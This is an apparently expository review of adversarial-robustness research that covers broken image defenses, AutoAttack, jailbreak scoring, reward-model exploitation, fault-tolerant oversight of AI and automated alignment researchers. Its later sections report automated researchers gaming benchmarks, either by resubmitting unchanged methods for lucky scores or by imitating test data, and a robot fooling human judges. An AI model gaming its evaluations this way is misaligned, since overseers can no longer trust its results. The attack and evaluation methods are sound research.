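| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
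| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Made with PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Made with Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Made with PGD, averaged over the noise | 30 | 22 | 8 |

PGD makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can, so the lead can fall a long way when noise is added. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the answer. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, which is the right technique for a randomized defense and helps the wrong answer survive noise. But PGD was still maximising the lead, so the network was far more confident than it would be on a normal photograph.

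An attacker needs an image that has an ordinary lead and an ordinary response to noise. Tramèr and colleagues took a real image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an $x'$ within the budget that gave nearly the same logits, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

An attack with a new objective always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting adversarial examples. A stronger version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, so it rejected real photographs more often than adversarial examples.

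Neither of these attacks needed a new technique. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### What AutoAttack can and cannot catch

Croce and Hein took a different view a month later. Published guidelines were not enough, they thought, because even researchers who tried to follow them got the evaluation wrong. The field needed a test that worked without hand-tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail:

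- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
- **Auto-PGD with a new loss** ignores the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
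- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help.

The new loss deals with the problem behind defensive distillation. If $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits and $z_y$ is the logit of the right class, its simplest form is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the logits are 10, 8 and 4 and the first class is correct, the new loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.33, whereas the gradient of the usual loss would vanish. This made a large difference on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 41.2% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

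AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of 49 networks without randomness. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The worst result was an MNIST defense that fell from 64% to 0%. The other 36 networks lost 10 points or less, so most of these published figures were too high but not worthless. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized networks, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and seven of them lost more than 10 points.

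The test also gave researchers a common way to compare defenses. By 2022, RobustBench covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

The second column matters because a defense can defeat all four of AutoAttack's attacks at once, even if its designers didn't intend it to. K-winners-take-all kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it, though the two tests may have used different trained networks. FAB had no effect, and nearly all of AutoAttack's success came from Square Attack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense and never claimed it was the strongest possible attack.

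### Sabre, broken four times

In 2024, six years after the ICLR study, a paper by Diallo and Patras with several of the same warning signs appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Their defense, Sabre, filters noise from an image and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against Sabre only 11% of the time, down from 29% for the best earlier defense.

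Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found results in the defense paper that no correct evaluation could produce. The defense paper reported about 93% accuracy at a maximum change of 0.5 per pixel, which is enough to turn every picture into the same grey. On recordings of spoken commands, it reported that accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under PGD. When Carlini showed these results to GPT-4 along with a published evaluation checklist, GPT-4 correctly explained what was wrong with each. The defense paper's baseline was also wrong, giving an adversarially trained MNIST network about 30% accuracy at a maximum change where such networks usually keep around 90%.

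Diallo and Patras changed their code after each of Carlini's first three attacks, and he attacked every new release.

| Release | Why gradient attacks failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy afterwards on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test replaced a usable gradient with a cruder one | Remove the replacement | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Insert a substitute gradient | 0% |
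| Third | A new step rounded to eight levels, so the gradient was zero | Skip the rounding while attacking | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The original error was to replace the gradient of Sabre's filter with BPDA, the substitute-gradient method. The filter already had a useful gradient, so the replacement weakened the attack. For the second release, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because Diallo and Patras had not yet supplied one. On MNIST, that release kept 79% accuracy, but only because it rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. An earlier paper had reported 87% for rounding alone.

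In a recorded talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows what appears to be the fourth break, though he doesn't name the defense. The network classifies 92% of unaltered images correctly. The designers' own attack raises accuracy to 100% on the images tested. Carlini then adds a minus sign to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy falls to about 5%.

The single-character correction defeated the defense in the fourth release of the code. The code that first accompanied the paper needed a different correction, also one line long. Carlini doubts that the fourth release could have produced the published results, since it gave 100% under PGD where the paper reported 93%.

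Diallo and Patras replied that natural images contain noise too, so filtering could make a classifier more accurate under attack than without one. They had understood an "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks, and considered an attack designed for Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. They accepted the theory that makes the result at 0.5 impossible, but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find the changes. That is true, but it also means that the 93% measures the attack's performance rather than Sabre's robustness.

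### An ensemble that beat AutoAttack

The second recent case had fewer obvious faults. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "ensemble everything everywhere". They tested it with AutoAttack and claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Following the network's gradient from a blank image towards "cat" also produced cat-like features, which usually happens only with robust networks.

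The defense makes copies of an image at several resolutions and adds noise to each. A single network processes them together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that a layer with very high scores can't dominate the result. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest of the adjusted scores for each class. An attacker who manipulates only one or two layers should therefore have little effect on the result.

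In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues trained the defense with the official code and attacked it in stages. The first row below is PGD, and each later row adds to the attack in the row before it. The figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
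| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Make the examples on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Finish with a few steps on the real defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Restart the last stage several times | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps helped it cope with the noise. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which had been masking the gradient, with a simple average during the search. Once the search had come close to an adversarial example this way, PGD could finish the search on the real defense.

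Zhang and colleagues didn't attack the version that scored 72%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reached their higher figures with larger networks and longer training, and had not released those models. They also reported that adding adversarial training raised robustness further, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that combination. The attack still shows that the new parts of the defense contributed very little, and that realistic-looking gradients are no evidence of security.

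A test that Zimmermann and colleagues had already proposed would have exposed the problem. The evaluator retrains a network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the evaluation attack on the modified network. An attack that misses examples known to exist is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original attack on this defense passed the test only 60% of the time.

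### Can language models do the checking?

If a good attack mostly takes patient work with known tools, a language-model agent might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this. They started with 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 distinct defenses with public code. They couldn't get most of that code to run within a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The remaining 46 papers gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, using code that people had rewritten to make it easy to analyse.

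An agent succeeds if it reduces a defense's accuracy below half its accuracy on unaltered images. The last two rows come from the final version of the study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Agent | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

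A model's score on the benchmark's simplified code is a poor guide to how well it breaks real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 look almost equal on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Anyone who tested only on the simplified code would have misjudged both how well the models do against real defenses and how they rank.

The agents worked in four stages, so the results also show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running correctly, obtained a gradient for 22, and broke 13 with a single-step attack and 11 with an iterative one. Old software caused much of the trouble, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library. But some failures were familiar. In one case, the agent got past a step without a gradient by inventing one that added up the pixels,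 which is useless for an attack. The agent never found the right fix when a defense had obfuscated gradients.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense for the models in the first version of the study. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack doesn't settle whether the defense works, because they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence, since a person may still break the defense.

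### Why do the errors recur?

The later breaks used techniques that were already in the literature, so a lack of tools can't explain why the errors recurred. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining problem as one of method. Unreleased code explains only part of it. The designers of all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had published their code or supplied it on request, whereas most of the ICLR 2018 papers had come without complete code. Better access made the errors easier to find but had not prevented them. Unusable code and missing models still delay checking, as in both 2024 cases.

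Carlini gave three reasons in 2020. The first is that evaluation is difficult, especially for people trained to make systems work rather than break them. This fits *The Odds are Odd*, which used a sensible adaptive attack with the wrong objective. It doesn't fit Sabre, because any reviewer could have seen that its reported 93% accuracy was impossible at the perturbation budget used.

His second reason, a shortage of qualified reviewers, fits that case better. Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers at the time, so a few would reach only reviewers who had never evaluated a defense.

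The third is incentives. Strong attacks take time to develop, and someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately using weak attacks.

Paper selection probably makes this worse. Suppose a conference receives 100 defenses. Ninety have sound tests, and the best of those improves on adversarial training by three points. The other ten have faulty tests that show gains of 20 points. If reviewers accept the ten most impressive results, every accepted defense will have a faulty test. Most networks lose only modest accuracy under AutoAttack, so real conferences are less extreme than this. But Carlini observes that reviewers are drawn to bold claims, and a faulty test is the easiest way to get a bold result. This would explain how striking failures can keep appearing at good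 conferences while ordinary practice improves.

Corrections are also slow to influence later work. Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net, an earlier defense that cleans up images in a similar way. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken ME-Net in 2020. Diallo and Patras knew this but did not mention it in their paper or try a similar attack on Sabre. Researchers also have little incentive to supply corrections, because breaking one defense generally isn't regarded as a contribution worth publishing. Attack papers therefore tend to cover eight to thirteen defenses at a time. They have refuted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses in this way, and some of those results must have stood unchallenged until researchers had broken enough defenses to fill a paper.

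Beneath these social causes is an asymmetry between attack and defense that conferences can't remove. An attacker needs only one image that fools the model, and anyone can check it in a second by running the model on it. A defender without a proof can only report that searches for such an image failed.

Defenses would be easier to evaluate if they claimed less. There are fewer attacks to rule out when the attacker can only query the model, or can change only part of the image. Carlini says that good papers with restricted threat models existed in 2020, but that conferences kept rejecting them in favour of defenses that promised robustness to everything.

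## Does the lesson carry over to safety methods for language models?

The lesson about weak tests carries over almost unchanged. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defenses for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The designers of most of these defenses had originally reported near-zero attack success. It is less clear whether a safety method that works on a small language model will also work on a large one. Researchers also disagree about how much people working on other kinds of safety can learn from the long effort to defend against small pixel changes.

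### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that their position reminded him of his own field's. It is easy to make a model look aligned by having it refuse plain requests for help with something terrible, but many rewordings of the same requests, known as jailbreaks, get an answer. An image classifier has the same gap between typical and worst-case behaviour when it does well on ordinary photographs but fails on images chosen to fool it.

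Carlini thinks alignment researchers have the harder problem, and that even stating it is difficult. An image classifier should give an altered image its original label, but nobody has written down a function that equals 1 whenever a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Such a function would also be hard to optimize, because a score that is always 0 or 1 doesn't show which changes to a prompt bring it closer to working. Researchers usually search instead for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how" or something similar. If that search fails, there may still be another way to get the answer. The search must also choose among tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, so it can't take the small gradient steps that work on pixels.

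Defenses for language models are hard to check. Nicholas Carlini comes from computer security, where people have to find the bugs in a compiled program one at a time, and he was surprised that gradient descent could find an image classifier's failures automatically. Even with that advantage, researchers wrote roughly nine thousand papers in ten years and, in his view, made very limited progress. Alignment researchers would not have that advantage. He advises them to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a subproblem, because he expects them to fail.

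He uses an imagined attacker to estimate the worst case, so his argument applies even if nobody wants to attack the model. If someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance either. But a successful attack doesn't show that the failure would ever happen without an attacker, since a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against chosen noise of the same size. Where there is no attacker, worst-case robustness may be a stricter standard than safety requires.

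Adam Gleave, of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, asked Carlini about the view that text should be easier to defend than images because it is discrete. Carlini agreed that it might be, since an image can have a million continuous inputs, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possible tokens. But he worried that language-model defenses would be much harder to evaluate. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language-model defense.

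The smaller space is still far too large to test in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token suffixes to a prompt.

### What counts as a successful attack?

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out Carlini's argument more fully, arguing that robustness problems for large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem was. Carlini and Tramèr are two of the paper's four authors, so it isn't independent support for Carlini's view.

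The perturbation budget gave every researcher roughly the same attacker. It suited images because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, so the attacked picture has to stay close to the original. But instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so attacks on language models have no natural limit on the prompt. Attackers can use role play, social engineering or very long inputs. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone could retrain one to get everything wrong. With no limits at all, even trivial cases count as successful attacks, such as a model repeating harmful text that the attacker put in the prompt.

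Rando and colleagues add that people still find worse failures than automated searches do. This affects defense as well as testing, because Mądry and colleagues could build adversarial training around PGD only because it generated strong attacks automatically, millions of times over. A defender who relies on people to find attacks can train only on those already discovered.

Evaluators also have to decide whether an attack worked, and they commonly ask a second language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and that attackers can fool judges too. If a defense filters replies using a model similar to the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful reply the judge misses.

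Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the scoring method matters by trying eight attacks on three open-weight models. One kind of attack, which translates the request into a language with little training text, was scored as successful 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% of the time by another language model following a published set of instructions. This is plausibly because a keyword list written for English misses refusals in other languages.

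The number of attempts also changes the result. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each request without altering the request. Every request had at least one success when replies were scored by keyword matching, and half did when they were scored by the language-model judge. A model that gives a harmful reply 0.7% of the time has about an even chance of giving at least one in 100 tries, but a test that samples a single reply will almost always miss the problem.

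Measurement errors nearly always favoured the defense in image research, but with language models a careless judge can also make an attack look far stronger than it is. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) complains that researchers routinely test attacks under favourable conditions that exaggerate the threat, while holding defenses to a stricter standard that few can meet. The drop from 96.0% to 2.7% gives that complaint some support, but defenses still need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

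Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their position. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassifications, because a chatbot can refuse ever to explain how to make explosives, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. But an attacker can break a request for those instructions into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot must never explain. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The researchers accept that this may generally be true, but think it mostly reflects better average behaviour, with little improvement in the worst case.

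They want researchers to keep attacking real products, which can be valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow, formal problems such as robustness to bounded pixel changes. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

### Were small pixel changes the wrong problem?

That recommendation assumes that solving the narrow problem would help with others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped for this when they proposed small bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Four years later, Goodfellow and four co-authors concluded in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) that it hadn't happened. The best solutions directly optimized accuracy under these bounded changes, and the resulting robustness didn't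 seem to extend to other threat models.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly objected to the claim, made in many papers, that small changes are a danger to real systems. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable and couldn't find a convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers who want to watch the fight won't mind. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image makes it from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

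They then attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose defense nobody had yet broken within its limit on the size of the change to an image. They replaced that limit with a requirement that the digit stay readable. The attack could change background pixels by any amount, but not the bright strokes or a two-pixel margin around them, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within six tries.

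An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Robust training often makes this easier. Based on error rates on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the attacker would need about 16 images on average to fool the most robust network and 200 to fool the best ordinary one.

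Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors, and the paper includes his view. He thought that what matters for security is whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it, and that designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defense costs $a$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, and a share $p$ of inputs comes from an attacker. The defense is worth having if

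$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Gilmer and colleagues give a break-even point of 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing, but that figure relies on an estimate of $b$ from a ten-step attack. If a longer attack removes the gain, as it did for the network that Kannan and colleagues released, $b$ is close to zero and the break-even point rises to nearly 100%. A reasonable way of choosing a defense can therefore lead to a bad decision if the test is weak.

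The criticism is strong against claims to protect a real system. It is weaker against work that uses small input changes to study what a network has learned, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for such work outside security. The criticism also doesn't make the history of failed defenses less informative, since the evaluation errors would be just as instructive if nobody ever attacked a real system by changing pixels.

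### When training is the attacker

The most obvious difference from the image problem is that many safety methods face no outside attacker. When companies train chatbots on human preferences, for example, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply people would prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Nobody is trying to fool the reward model, but training reinforces replies that score highly, including some that the reward model has scored too high by mistake.

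Suppose a reward model scores replies sensibly, except for the one in a thousand that is gibberish, which it scores above all others. A chatbot that gives its first reply will produce gibberish 0.1% of the time. If it writes 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the rate is 1.6%. With 1,000 replies it is 63%. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, and the rate rises only because the chatbot searches through more replies. Single-step adversarial training failed in a similar way, when training reduced the networks' loss by weakening the attack.

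FAR.AI built a broader argument on this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main system. If the helpers have adversarial examples, the main system may learn to exploit them. The risk depends largely on whether training rewards it for doing so. FAR.AI rated the risk as high when a helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does, and as low to medium for methods that imitate human behaviour and for tools that only audit a finished system. It described these ratings as subjective. Even an audit can create some pressure to exploit the auditing tool, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably adjust the training and try again after a failed check.

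The essay predicts that the weakness will last. Its main evidence that greater ability doesn't remove it comes from the game of Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. A later version still won 76% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The essay gives, as a guess, a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never will be. "Solved" here means that nobody could practically exploit such systems to cause a catastrophe, which is much less demanding than classifying every altered picture correctly.

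FAR.AI therefore favours fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable. The main system should not be able to query the tools that audit it, and its training should not use the audit results. Several independent checks are better than one, because any check that works can give a warning. Designers can also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current overseer. This can work even if an exploit succeeds against the overseer once, as long as the same exploit doesn't succeed again.

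One part of this approach is already standard. When companies train on a reward model, they usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(z)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\hat r(z)$ is the reward model's score for a reply $z$, $\pi$ is the chatbot being trained, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL term measures how much the two models' replies differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works rather like a perturbation budget for training, but a designer can enforce it, while no one can make a real attacker respect a limit on pixel changes. That makes the problem more manageable than defending against outsiders, though a tighter limit also leaves less room for improvement.

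This approach is close to what Carlini recommends, since it tries to avoid having to solve adversarial robustness first. It may still require some robustness, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, so several checks that look independent could fail together. The essay says that fault tolerance needs more work before anyone can judge it.

### Clear targets, cheap gradients and late corrections

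Researchers can also find their mistakes more easily with image defenses than with safety methods for language models, because image classification has definite right answers and gradients take little compute. Evaluations of image defenses still went wrong, which is a reason to expect more errors in fields without those advantages.

Another difference may help alignment researchers. An image benchmark counts every misclassification equally, but a safety method might only need to prevent catastrophes. FAR.AI gives the example of a reward model for a self-driving car that assigns 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The resulting behaviour would be annoying but not deadly. Ruling out a short list of disasters could be easier than ruling out every error, if someone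 can write the list.

However, a mistake discovered late could do much more harm in alignment research. When Athalye and colleagues broke the ICLR defenses, the designers lost a result and other researchers learned from the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes as safely, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. The paper also points out that researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and probes of a model's internal workings. A wrong belief about what a proxy shows can introduce the same error into many results.

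Training against known failures has a related weakness because it removes only the failures that the tests can find. The model eventually passes the tests whether or not it is safe.

### Ideas that did grow out of small experiments

If researchers had dismissed every method tested only in small experiments, they would have discarded some of the field's best ideas. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried adversarial training on MNIST, and a version of it now leads the ImageNet rankings. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and it later became a standard part of training chatbots.

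The small experiments also left questions open in both cases. The early work on MNIST identified adversarial training as a good principle but didn't show which version of it would last.

Early work on training from human preferences gave warning of later problems. In one simulated task, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't, which fooled the people judging it. FAR.AI cites this as an example of training that exploits human feedback, and notes that reward models for language make comparable mistakes, such as giving high scores to gibberish. A small experiment can be very useful for discovering how a method fails, even if it is little help in predicting how often the failure will occur at scale.

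We can't judge from these two successes how much to trust the next small result. People remember them because they worked, and many other ideas looked just as good on MNIST. A fair estimate would need a list of every method that succeeded in small tests, including the forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have made one for language models.

### From small language models to large ones

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence on model size. They tested models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. These tasks have a definite right answer, so a program can check whether an attack succeeded. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text.

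Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. A gradient-guided attack on models judging whether film reviews were positive succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Someone who had tested only film reviews would have concluded that making a model larger was enough to make it more robust.

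Size did help once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models learned more from each attacked example, although they needed more computation to reach the same robustness. The researchers also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender used more for training. On a logarithmic plot of the attacker's computation against the defender's, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would force the attacker to use only 41% more.

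The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually have the advantage with large enough models. This extrapolates from results with general-purpose attacks, and a more specialised attack might do better. But these experiments show that automated attacks on text can work well when the target is clear, which suggests that vague goals cause at least some of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe.

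Recent work at Anthropic tests more directly whether safety methods transfer to larger models. In two studies, Claude models acted as automated researchers that proposed, tried and improved training methods.

| Where the automated researchers developed the method | Where the method was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion weights | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 points better, not statistically significant |
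| Models with about 2 to 7 billion weights | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Gains remained |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | The same model | 65% of the safety gap closed, against 72% for the released version |

The first row covers the best method from the earlier study, which did well on small open models but produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in its production training system. According to The Decoder, the company suspects that this may be partly due to how the production model expresses preferences. It also acknowledged that automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with. A detector that checks whether the border of a digit is black also exploits a quirk of its dataset. Anthropic evaluated the production model in only one simple way, so it might have missed some effect of the method.

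The second row is better news. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and a tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem they used three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

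A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when progress is uneven, so a method can't succeed by doing very well on only one test. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.57 but have a geometric mean of 0.40, and if any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

For all ten problems, the highest-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used the unseen benchmark to choose one leading method per problem and tried it on a larger model. The gains remained, and they also appeared in nearly all of a further set of tests in which an automated auditor conversed with the model to provoke bad behaviour. When the automated researchers optimized only one benchmark, the results did not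 generalize. This supports the idea that variety in the tests matters as well as model size.

A factor of 4.7 is still fairly small. It separates a model with two billion weights from one with fewer than ten billion, and commercial models are presumably much larger. The jailbreak benchmarks covered three kinds of attack (added strings of text, role play and rewording), so a method that handles all of them could still fail against a new kind. Some of the automated researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it built training data to imitate the benchmark. The monitoring may have missed other cheating.

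In the Claude Opus 4.8 experiment, Anthropic says that Claude needed only 60 hours and just over 2,000 training examples to come close to the released model's alignment score. But the automated researcher developed the method on the large model itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method found on a small model would transfer. Searching directly on large models may make such transfer unnecessary, if it becomes affordable. Chen and colleagues caution that they treated and measured only ten problems, so the score doesn't describe the model's alignment as a whole.

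## What should a safety method show before it leaves a small benchmark?

Three papers by researchers who spent years breaking defenses give advice on how to test one (Carlini and Wagner, 2017; Athalye et al., 2018; Carlini et al., 2019). Their recommendations overlap heavily. Most of the papers that Carlini and Wagner examined had followed none of them, although some seem obvious.

The checks below summarize the advice. The history of failed defenses suggests three additions: comparison with a trivial baseline, results at several scales, and attacks by outsiders as well as by the designers.

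| Criterion | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| A precise claim | It gives the dataset, distance measure, budget, attacker's knowledge and accuracy, so one result could refute it |
| A trivial baseline | The method beats the simplest rule that exploits the dataset |
| A second, harder dataset | It lacks the first dataset's peculiarities, and the attack on it is just as strong |
| Several scales | The gain over a baseline appears at three or more sizes, under the same attack |
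| Enough attack computation | Doubling the attack's steps and restarts doesn't lower accuracy further |
| An attack that finds known flaws | It succeeds on a version of the defense with a planted flaw |
| An outside attack | People with no stake in the method designed an attack on its final version |
| Released code and models | A stranger can run the exact model behind the published figures |

Carlini and colleagues call their own, much longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, doesn't pass them all. Researchers should therefore explain a failed check before deciding whether to reject the method.

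### A claim that one result could refute

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a good claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone who reduces accuracy to 80% under those conditions has refuted it. Nobody can refute "our method makes networks more robust" in this way. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

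The designers of a defense can limit the attacker, but not in any way they like. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model must let the attacker know the network's architecture and training method and query the network. They also reject artificial limits on computation, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. Attackers must respect the limits the designers set.

An evaluation of a detector should report both the share of attacks it catches and the share of ordinary images it wrongly rejects, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detector is useful. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of the attacks and reject no ordinary images, which could be useful, or catch 90% of the attacks and reject 70% of ordinary images, which is useless. Carlini and Wagner ask evaluations to report at least the share of attacks caught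 when the detector rejects 1% of ordinary images.

### Baselines, datasets and scales

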